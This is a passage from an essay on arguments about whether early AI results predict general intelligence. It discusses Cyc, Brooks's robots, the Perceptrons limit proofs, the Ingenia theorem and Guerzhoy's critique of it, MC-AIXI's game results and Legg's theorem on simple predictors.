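In his opinion, money and people were the main obstacles to a mildly intelligent robot, while Dreyfus mistook them for a Turing barrier.

Papert was right that a small failure rarely shows that something is impossible, as the later success of chess programs showed. But if an experiment is too small for its failure to be strong evidence, its success is weak evidence too. The first-step fallacy concerns only using a result to predict whether the whole project will succeed, not using it to choose the next experiment. Papert believed that money and people were the main obstacles because he thought intelligence emerges from knowledge and operations on it, a view Dreyfus disputed.

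Winograd came to side more with the critics. By 1988 he had "lost faith" in AI, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, and was teaching Martin Heidegger's philosophy in his computer science course at Stanford. They quote him on "the difficulty of formalizing the commonsense background" that determines which goals and strategies are relevant. In a 1991 interview he complained that the pressure to give demonstrations had led AI researchers to build "Potemkin villages", which looked good when demonstrated but had too little behind them to work more generally. He had already warned in 1973, with other people's programs in mind, that a program's output can deceive because its author may have picked a problem that a special trick will solve.

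Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance on a narrow task brings general AI closer. People had said this about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3. Mitchell repeats Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She considers common sense the obstacle that people keep failing to foresee.

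### Does the fallacy prove too much?

Some early successes did lead to much greater ones. The Wright brothers' longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by 1905 they could stay up for more than half an hour. GPT-3, one of Mitchell's own examples, grew out of smaller language models and led to far more capable ones. These cases would refute the idea of a first-step fallacy if it meant that early successes never lead anywhere.

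An early success isn't enough by itself to justify the prediction, but a series of results from the same method can help. Researchers had such a series for language models, because they fitted scaling laws to smaller models before training the largest. Nobody had anything similar for SHRDLU, which was one program about one table. Somebody would have had to write new procedures for each new subject, and no measurements suggested that the work per subject would fall.

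Even a series of results can mislead. A monkey that climbs taller and taller trees makes steady progress, but it can get no higher than the tallest tree. To judge whether progress will continue, one also needs some idea of what limits the method and whether people can get more of it. Airplanes were limited by their engines and controls, which engineers could improve. Language models have been limited mainly by data and computing power, which companies have been able to buy. SHRDLU was limited by its hand-written knowledge, and an effort to supply more such knowledge began in 1984.

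### Cyc: forty years of writing down common sense

Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, to write down the knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader already knows it. For example, people can't be in two places at once, and a glass of water should stay upright when you carry it. Staff entered such facts and rules by hand in a formal language, and reasoning programs drew conclusions from them. Lenat hoped that during the 1990s Cyc would gather enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading.

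In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the eventual total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Rules and assertions are not quite the same unit, but Cyc ended up with roughly 120 times as many entries as Lenat had planned. According to Dreyfus, Minsky once thought that 100,000 facts would be enough.

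Cyc's designers faced the problem of joining worlds, and they gave up on a single consistent body of knowledge. They divided Cyc's knowledge into thousands of contexts, called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. In one context vampires do not exist, while in another, about the novel *Dracula*, Dracula is a vampire. This prevents contradictions, but the program then has to choose the right contexts for each question, which again requires knowing what is relevant.

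The company Lenat founded to develop Cyc sold useful specialised applications, including one that helped medical researchers query patient records. But Cyc never became able to learn most things by reading, and never came close to general intelligence. By the time Lenat died in 2023, language models trained on ordinary text could answer a much wider range of everyday questions than Cyc could.

Cyc is the best evidence about whether adding rules by hand leads to AGI, because its staff kept going well past the point where their founder had expected success. The evidence isn't conclusive, since something new might happen if Cyc grew from 30 million assertions to a billion. At Cyc's average cost of about $7 per assertion, a billion would cost around $7 billion, which a large company could afford. But nothing in Cyc's record gives a reason to expect a different result at that size.

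### Brooks's insects and Kirsh's reply

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, thought the mistake was to start with a piece of human intelligence in a make-believe world. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he proposed starting with simple, complete creatures that cope with the real world. He complained that designers of micro-worlds had done the difficult part themselves. SHRDLU never had to pick out a block from shadows and clutter, because its database already listed B1 as a block. Von Neumann gave the same warning about choosing parts that already solve the problem.

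Brooks built his robots in layers. In an early one, the lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, without a central model of the world. Another robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and collected empty soda cans. When it had found a can, its wheels stopped in front of it, and the arm started to reach because the wheels had stopped, with no message from the vision system to the arm. A six-legged robot called Genghis used 57 very simple control units to walk over rough ground and follow people by their body heat.

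Brooks cited the timetable of evolution to support his programme. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and insects about 450 million years ago, while humans have existed for only a few million years. Evolution therefore took almost 90% of that time to produce insects. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about, sense its surroundings and survive.

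This is weak evidence, since the time evolution took to produce something doesn't necessarily reflect how hard it is to engineer. Flowers appeared long after insects, but that doesn't mean someone who can build an insect can easily build a flower. The argument is also another inference from a first step, as the philosopher David Kirsh suggested in the title of his reply, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991).

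Kirsh agreed that creatures can do a surprising amount without thinking, if their senses are tuned to the right features of their surroundings. But he argued that some activities require concepts, which let a creature treat things that look different as the same kind of thing and reason about them when they are absent. A robot can avoid a wall by reacting to it, but it can't prepare for next winter that way because next winter isn't there to react to. People also predict what others will do, take advice, follow new recipes and say things nobody has said before. Kirsh thought concepts either make these activities possible or make them much easier to compute, so adding more reactive layers would not be enough.

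On that point he seems to have been right. Brooks's approach led to practical robots, and the company he co-founded has sold tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners. In 1993 he began a more ambitious project, a humanoid robot called Cog that was meant to develop abilities step by step, as a child does. The project ended about ten years later without getting near a child's abilities. Language models later learned to hold a conversation and reason about absent things without ever having had a body, the opposite of the order Brooks had expected.

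## Limit proofs from small models: Perceptrons and the Ingenia theorem

In his 1968 reply to Dreyfus, Papert argued that the failure of a small program is weak evidence about what larger ones can do. A year later he and Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs that a simple learning machine cannot do certain tasks. The two positions are consistent because a proof can cover every possible setting of a machine's weights, whereas a failed experiment covers only one program. But a proof applies only to machines and tasks that satisfy its assumptions. Some readers took *Perceptrons* to rule out neural networks in general, and in 2024 a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists drew an even broader conclusion about AGI from a theorem about learning.

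### What a single-layer perceptron can compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s and built one as a physical machine. A grid of light sensors, called the retina, registers an image. Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensors and switches on or off according to a fixed rule. A response unit, which is a single artificial neuron, outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the association units' outputs exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the weights in this sum, which is why people call the machine single-layer. Rosenblatt's training rule adjusts them after each mistake and is guaranteed to find correct weights if there are any.

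Minsky and Papert asked for which tasks there are any. The best-known failure is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose there are two association units, which simply pass on the inputs x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂. The weights and threshold then have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Both inputs off: 0 ≤ θ
- Only x₁ on: w₁ > θ
- Only x₂ on: w₂ > θ
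- Both inputs on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is at least 0, we have 2θ ≥ θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. That contradicts the last inequality, so no weights work, regardless of training.

Adding an association unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, with a weight of −2, solves the problem. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and θ = 0.5, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as required. The common statement that perceptrons can't compute exclusive-or is therefore true only if no association unit depends on both inputs.

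For this reason Minsky and Papert classified tasks by their order. The order of a task is the smallest number *k* such that a perceptron can do it with association units that each depend on at most *k* points of the retina. Exclusive-or has order 2. If a task's order stays small as the retina grows, many simple units can do the task together. If the order keeps growing, some unit has to cover more and more of the retina, and the designer has only moved the difficult part of the task into that unit.

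The parity task, deciding whether an odd number of points are on, has the highest possible order, which is *n* on a retina of *n* points. Parity depends only on how many points are on, so averaging any solution over all rearrangements of the points gives another solution. After averaging, the total depends only on *m*, the number of points that are on. If no unit depends on more than *k* points, the total is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. It must be above the threshold when *m* is odd but not when *m* is even, so it must switch sides *n* times as *m* goes from 0 to *n*. Only a polynomial of degree *n* or more can do that. On a retina of 20 by 20 points, at least one unit would have to depend on all 400.

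Another task is to decide whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece. In one example, three long horizontal bars lie one above another, and at each end a short stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If one stroke goes up and the other down, the figure is connected. If both go up, the bottom bar is detached, and if both go down, the top bar is. Each association unit takes input from only a small region, so none covers both ends. When both strokes start up, moving either one down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. The two moves affect different units, so making both raises the total even further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in exclusive-or, with the ends of the bars as the two inputs.

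Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness, which is the number of points a perceptron's units must each be able to look at to tell whether a figure is connected, grows without limit as the image grows. This is true even if each unit can look at points scattered across the whole image.

### The conjecture about more layers

All of these theorems are about machines with one layer of trained weights. The extra unit that solved exclusive-or is itself a threshold unit, which switches on when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, so a two-layer network can express the function. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function of a fixed number of inputs, but they lacked a good general way to train the earlier layers. Rosenblatt's rule compares a unit's output with the correct one, and the training examples give correct outputs only for the last unit.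 Olazaran (1993), in *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, calls the training of multilayer networks a "reverse salient", a military term for a part of the front that has fallen behind and holds up the advance.

Minsky and Papert proved nothing general about training multilayer networks. Near the end of *Perceptrons*, they wrote that they expected the extension to many layers to be "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

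The judgement turned out to be wrong. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in the network contributes to the error. It works because the units respond smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1, so a small change in any weight produces a small change in the error, which gradient descent can use. Networks with one extra layer learned exclusive-or and small versions of parity, and today's language models are many-layered networks trained by backpropagation. Minsky and Papert had some reason to be wary, because gradient descent still fails to learn some functions that networks can express. Their theorems remain true, but they apply to machines that hardly anyone builds now.

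*Perceptrons* probably discouraged American funders, but it wasn't the only cause of the decline in neural network research. The popular history credits the book with ending the field's funding for more than a decade. By 1969, however, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had already moved to adaptive filters for signals, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved to a robot that planned with symbols. Some research on neural networks continued through the 1970s. Olazaran argues that the "official" reading of the debate, on which neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own resources and authority. Researchers could interpret the same results in different ways, and they rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert (1988) mocked the standard version as a fairy tale about two sister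 sciences, one natural and one artificial, that gave him a part.

People still make conjectures of this kind. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, recalls one from 2020. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noticed that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem. GPT-3, which came out the same year, could do such sums.

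### The Ingenia theorem

*Perceptrons* was mostly about what a network can express. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that the difficulty is learning. They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, so some program behaves like a person, but they ask whether anyone could find such a program by training on examples of human behaviour.

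They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method that exists now or will ever exist. She has perfect data, in the form of pairs of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a person might display in it. A string of *n* bits describes each situation. For each one, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows:

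- She is given a size limit *K* and a way to draw samples from a distribution D of situations and behaviours.
- She must find a program A, no longer than *K*, whose behaviour is human-like with probability at least |B_s|/|B| + ε(*n*).
- She needs to succeed only with probability δ(*n*).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. ε and δ may be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose that situations are 1,000 bits long (*n* = 1,000) and that one of two possible behaviours is human-like in each situation. If ε and δ are both 1/*n*, the program has to be right only 50.1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia may fail to find such a program in 999 of 1,000 attempts.

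According to the theorem, even this is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case of it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size. Van Rooij and her colleagues show that AI-by-Learning is intractable by using a reduction, which means showing that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for another problem already known to be hard.

The other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, involves a source of samples (x, y), where x is a string of *n* bits and y is a single bit. Either some efficient program of at most a given size predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which, given a promise that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are very different.

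Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. She could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance like this:

1. Treat each x as a "situation" and each y as the "behaviour", and run M on samples from the source.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the program that scores best.
4. If it clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

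If a perfect program exists, M will eventually find one that does better than chance, which it can't do if none exists. With the numbers above, 5,000 runs would leave less than a 1% chance that M failed every time, and tens of millions of test samples per run would be enough to tell 50.1% from 50%. The work is large but grows only as a power of *n*. Dr. Ingenia could therefore use M to quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution, so M can't exist. The argument depends on some unproved assumptions, such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe and which says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

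Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that machine learning will not produce AGI within the next few decades, and that current systems are "decoys". They argue that because engineers have limited time, whatever they produce must come from a fast method or from a slow one that they cut short. Either way, the product would fail to approximate human behaviour, however impressive it looks. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also say that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, since assembling the pieces would have to be intractable too.

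### Is human behaviour an arbitrary distribution?

The reduction works only if M can learn from the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance. Those samples have nothing to do with people and can come from any source that an efficient program could simulate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D therefore refers to the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument but to an arbitrary distribution in the proof. The appendix requires M to learn "regardless" of which distribution it gets. A method might learn human behaviour very well and be useless on the samples that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The theorem shows that no fast method learns everything learnable in principle, and computer scientists have known versions of that result since the 1980s.

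Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection. Nothing in the mathematics changes, so the same reasoning would prove that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. But in 2012 a neural network learned to do it, ranking the correct label first out of 1,000 about 60% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Small *n* doesn't explain this success, since a full-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits. The same reasoning would even prove it intractable to learn whether an image is brighter than a medium grey.

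Language, which van Rooij and her colleagues explicitly include, gives a similar result. Here the situation is the text so far, and the behaviour is the next piece of text. If a model has 50,000 pieces to choose from and 500 of them would be plausible, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time. Current language models choose a plausible piece almost every time. If the theorem applied to human text, these models should not exist, because they far exceed the low level of performance it rules out.

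The relation between situations and human behaviour need not be arbitrary just because people can deal with an unlimited range of new situations. The paper gives this domain-generality as a reason why no fixed, narrow model will do, and a defender of the proof might reply that it makes human cognition special. But a simple rule can cover an unlimited range of cases, as one short rule is enough to add any of the infinitely many pairs of numbers. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where human moves obey the rules of the game, which excludes most conceivable distributions before training begins.

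Defenders of the proof could also reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as any algorithm. Guerzhoy accepts that such cases may exist. For example, someone could encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner without the key could predict the output. But failing to predict it wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than a person, because other people can't predict it either. People also write down the intermediate steps of most algorithms they carry out, which makes the algorithms easier to learn. To repair the proof this way, its defenders would have to find behaviour that is both unlearnable and important to human-like intelligence.

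A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learner to prefer some patterns over others before it has seen any data. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small filters at every position in an image, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. No bias is good for every distribution, but a suitable one can make a particular distribution easy to learn. Nobody has proved that human behaviour lacks a suitable bias, or that engineers will find one good enough for AGI.

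These objections also weaken the claim that the theorem gives a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and her colleagues inferred that real engineers have a harder job than Dr. Ingenia because she has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Those conditions do make her job easier, but her method also has to work on every distribution, which no real engineer's method has to do.

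A summary on the Dutch language and literature website Neerlandistiek (2024) states the result more cautiously than the paper's abstract does, as hardness "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Machine learning consists largely of making such assumptions and testing whether they suit the data.

In a later review, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion and add that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI. They allow that AI systems may mimic people on well-circumscribed tasks, but they don't discuss the objection about distributions. Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in the same journal as the theorem, according to his 2026 paper. That paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by whether they claim that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable, impossible for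 such models to represent, or not a computation at all. Many are claims about learnability, including some that look like claims about what a model can represent.

Guerzhoy also argues, more speculatively, that if no physical process could tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. But his earlier reply suggests a third possibility, that the problem is hard in general but the case on Earth was easy. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success doesn't directly contradict the Ingenia theorem.

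Guerzhoy's main objection seems decisive against the claim that the Ingenia theorem proves AGI infeasible. The theorem does refute the argument that, because human cognition is computable, some learning method is guaranteed to find it given good enough data. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. The theorem leaves open the empirical question of whether a learning method can find a good enough approximation of human cognition from available data.

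### When a limit proof carries over

Sorting is a clear example of where a limit proof applies to real programs. Any program that sorts a list only by comparing pairs of items needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, because it must distinguish *n*! possible orders and each comparison at best halves the number that remain. For a million items, that is about 18.5 million comparisons. The limit holds for every such program on any computer, and anyone can check whether a program sorts only by comparing.

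Programmers can still avoid this limit in two ways. If the items are whole numbers of limited length, a program can sort them digit by digit into bins without comparing them, just as adding a layer avoids the limits proved in *Perceptrons*. The sorting limit is also a worst-case limit, so it guarantees only that some inputs are hard. If the list is already in order, a program can confirm this with 999,999 comparisons.

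The second escape matters for the Ingenia theorem. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. It is intractable in general if P ≠ NP, but Guerzhoy notes that a fast method always works if each condition involves at most two variables. Engineers routinely solve SAT problems with a million variables when checking computer chips, because those problems have a structure that the solving programs exploit. It would be a mistake to conclude that a particular SAT problem is intractable because SAT is intractable in general, and it is the same mistake to conclude that human behaviour is intractable to learn because arbitrary distributions are.

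Results of this kind imply that, for every method, the computation needed on some inputs eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*, but they don't establish how large *n* must be before this matters. Establishing a limit on practical AI would require an estimate of the computation needed for tasks of realistic size.

Cryptographers come closer to what a limit proof about AGI would need. They design ciphers so that messages are hard to decode for typical keys, since a cipher secure only in the worst case would be useless. They also know exactly which distribution the keys come from, because they chose it. Some researchers who study prediction try to be similarly specific. The University of Cambridge reports that Matthew Colbrook and his colleagues constructed "adversaries" to work out which types of physical system are hard or impossible to predict with a particular AI method, and which types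 the method could be adapted for.

To rule out AGI with a proof of this kind, one would first have to describe the distribution of human behaviour precisely enough to prove something about it, and then show that typical cases are hard at the accuracy AGI requires. Cognitive scientists are far from having such a description, and anyone who had one would also know a lot about how to build AGI.

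## MC-AIXI: a small agent designed to be general

The Ingenia theorem rules out a fast method that can learn every learnable distribution. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had ignored speed and mathematically defined AIXI, an agent that pursues rewards in an unknown environment, which can be anything a computer program could simulate. Nobody can build AIXI, but between 2009 and 2011 Hutter, Joel Veness and three colleagues published MC-AIXI, a small program that approximates it. MC-AIXI learned several simple games from experience alone, and some people take it as evidence that general intelligence is simple and therefore achievable.

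### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every computer program that could be producing those observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the environment. It discards the programs that contradict its history, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

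Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write this as a single formula, which is easier to read in two parts. One part gives the weight of a history:

ξ(x₁…xₖ | a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₖ) = x₁…xₖ

The other part uses these weights to choose the action in cycle t:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(xₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(xₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × ξ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ | a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

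- aₖ is the action in cycle k, xₖ is the observation and reward that follow it, and rₖ is the reward alone.
- U is a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₖ) is its output when it runs program q with the actions as input.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.
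- m is the number of further cycles that AIXI looks ahead.
- Each Σ(x) adds up the possible observations and rewards, and each max(a) assumes that AIXI will take the best action when it gets there. The "arg max" is the first action of the best plan.

For example, suppose the observations so far are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A program that alternates 0 and 1 forever fits them, and so does one that alternates for six digits and then outputs only zeros. The first program is shorter, so AIXI mostly expects a 0 followed by a 1.

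No computer can carry out this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some run forever without producing their next output. Because of the halting problem, no procedure can always tell which ones. A computer could approach the correct weights by running more programs for longer, but it could never determine how close it was. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) therefore describes AIXI as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

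### How MC-AIXI predicts and plans

MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's predictions and planning with methods a computer can run. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, a name for methods based on random sampling.

MC-AIXI predicts with context tree weighting, a technique from data compression. The program writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which specify how many recent bits to use. In one such tree, the prediction depends on only the last bit if that bit was a 1, and on the last two bits if it was a 0. For each of these three cases, the program counts the zeros and ones that came next. After *a* zeros and *b* ones in a given case, it gives the next bit a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being a 1.

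Simpler trees get more weight, as simpler programs do in AIXI. If trees may look back at most three bits, a tree that ignores history has weight 1/2, and the tree just described has weight 1/32. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, and each further bit roughly squares the number. MC-AIXI looked back up to 96 bits, but it could still compute the exact average over all the trees because they share parts. At each branching point, MC-AIXI gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. For each new bit, it updates only one point per level.

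MC-AIXI plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Listing them is infeasible even a few steps ahead. The version of Pac-Man it played has four actions and 65,536 possible observations at each step, so there are about 5 × 10^21 possible futures four steps long.

### One decision in the Tiger game

In a standard test problem called Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the gold and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. The game starts again after the agent opens a door, and the agent isn't told any of these rules.

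Suppose MC-AIXI has already played for a long time. In the current game it has listened once and heard the tiger on the left.

1. **It predicts what each action would lead to.** If it has opened the right-hand door 100 times in this situation and found gold 85 times, it estimates the probability of gold as 85.5/101, or about 0.85.
2. **It evaluates opening a door.** The right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. A new game then begins, where the best single action is to listen for −1, so the total over two steps is −7.5. The same calculation for the left-hand door gives −84.5.
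3. **It evaluates listening again.** This costs 1 point. With probability 0.745 the second report agrees with the first, which makes it about 97% likely that the gold is on the right, so opening that door is worth about 6.7 points. With probability 0.255 the reports conflict, and the best next action is to listen once more. The total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7.
4. **It acts and learns.** It listens, receives a new report and updates its counts.

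The real program looked five steps ahead in Tiger and estimated these values by simulation. Each simulation starts from the present and follows branches already explored. When it reaches a new branch, it takes random actions until it is five steps ahead. The program then includes the total reward in the running average of every branch along the way.

To decide which action to simulate next, MC-AIXI rescales each action's average reward to between 0 and 1 and adds a bonus of C√((ln T)/Tₐ), where T is the number of simulations so far, Tₐ is the number that tried that action, and C is a constant. If C is 1, then after 100 simulations an action with 80 tries gets a bonus of 0.24 and one with 10 tries gets 0.68. The search therefore concentrates on promising actions without abandoning the others. To play Tiger well, MC-AIXI needed 25,000 simulations per decision, which took about 11 seconds on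 a workstation.

### What MC-AIXI learned

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems. It learned each one from scratch, taking many random actions to explore. They then turned off the random exploration and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. In eight of the problems it came close to the best possible play:

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Cycles of experience | Average reward per cycle |
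|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | Find the goal among four cells that look identical | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese while sensing only the nearest walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open a door | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | Listen while seated, then stand up to open a door | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4×4 grid | Reach one corner without seeing its own position | 25,000 | 0.24 |
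| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

These scores are good. In Tiger, an agent that listens until one side is two reports ahead averages about 1.08 points per cycle, and MC-AIXI's 1.12 matches that, allowing for luck. In tic-tac-toe a win earns 2 points and takes at least three moves, so no strategy can average more than 0.67. In Kuhn poker the best possible average against that opponent is 1/18, or 0.056, which rounds to MC-AIXI's score.

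The ninth problem was Pac-Man in a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts and about 10^60 possible states. In each cycle the agent received 16 bits instead of a view of the whole maze. These bits described the adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in a straight line of sight, how close the nearest food was, and whether a power pill was active. The agent earned 10 points for eating a food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught.

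MC-AIXI's Pac-Man scores rose with more experience and with more search, but nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Each cycle took 26 bits to record, so the 96 bits it used for prediction covered fewer than four moves. In a corridor with nothing in sight, those moves look much the same, which probably explains some of the erratic behaviour.

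Veness and colleagues name two main limitations. First, the agent performs poorly if no suffix tree of limited depth predicts the environment well, and it needs a prohibitive amount of experience if only a large tree does. They say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. At 8 bits per pixel, 96 bits cover only 12 pixels of a black-and-white photograph. Second, the agent cannot decide when to explore the way AIXI does. AIXI explores whenever the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss, but working this out over a realistic planning distance takes too much computation. They therefore had to add random exploration, and they chose its rate, the planning distance and the memory length separately for each problem.

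A suffix tree can also take a long time to learn a simple rule, because it can only use a distant bit after branching on all the more recent ones. If the bit it needs is 20 places back, the tree may have to learn about a million situations separately. A person playing tic-tac-toe learns once, for the whole board, not to play on an occupied square, but Veness, Ng and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version, reports that learning this rule was the main difficulty in the game.

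### Does MC-AIXI show that general intelligence is simple?

The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AIXI is the best possible general agent, and its definition fits on one line.
2. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a short program, and it behaves intelligently in several different games.
3. So general intelligence is simple, and people can achieve it by improving the approximation.

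No program can compute AIXI, the best general agent in theory, and MC-AIXI has a short core but isn't the best general agent. A claim from an internet forum confuses the two when it says that the best general agent fits in a few hundred lines of C. It adds that only "non-general" abilities such as vision, language and humour are hard to program. But a system without vision or language would not be an AGI in the usual sense, so most of the work of building one would remain.

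Hutter defined a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length and runs each for a limited time. This agent could also have short code. But there are about 10^301 programs that are 1,000 bits long, the length of 125 characters of text, so no computer could run them all.

Defenders can reply that people often approximate calculations they can't carry out exactly. Engineers can calculate integrals without adding up infinitely many slices under a curve because they know how many slices a given accuracy requires. With the simplest standard method, doubling the number of slices cuts the error to about a quarter if the curve is smooth. Veness and colleagues prove that MC-AIXI's predictions also improve with experience, but only in environments that suffix trees can represent, and the experience required grows with the size of the tree.

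MC-AIXI's test results don't show that its approach could lead to AGI, because methods with no prospect of reaching AGI could have passed most of the same tests. The opposing view is right about this, but it also holds that "some" intelligent behaviour doesn't show that an approach is useful. A parrot can learn simple language tasks, for example, but nobody concludes that people should build language software out of parrots. This is too dismissive of MC-AIXI, whose scores improved when it had more experience and more time to search.

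U-Tree, an algorithm from 1996, also performed well on most of the problems used to test MC-AIXI. When Veness and colleagues replaced MC-AIXI's tree search with a cruder planner, which tries each action and then continues at random, the average reward fell by at most 0.05 in seven of the eight problems compared. The exception was Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in that order, and the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Veness and colleagues suggest that their problems were too simple for planning several steps ahead to matter much. Success on such problems is very weak evidence that the method leads to AGI.

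"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" makes the much narrower claim that the theory of AIXI can lead to a practical algorithm. This was unclear before MC-AIXI, and one working program was enough to settle it.

### Legg's theorem on simple predictors

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved a limit on how simple a powerful predictor can be. He considers programs that read a sequence of bits and predict the next bit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*.

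For any predictor, the proof constructs a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the extra instructions take 200 bits, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. The predictor therefore can't learn every sequence up to that complexity, even with unlimited time and data. The theorem also applies to agents such as MC-AIXI, because they have to predict which actions will lead to rewards.

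This doesn't show that an AGI must be a long program. The proof constructs its sequence to defeat one particular predictor, and nobody has shown that anything in the real world resembles that sequence. Guerzhoy made a similar objection to the Ingenia theorem.

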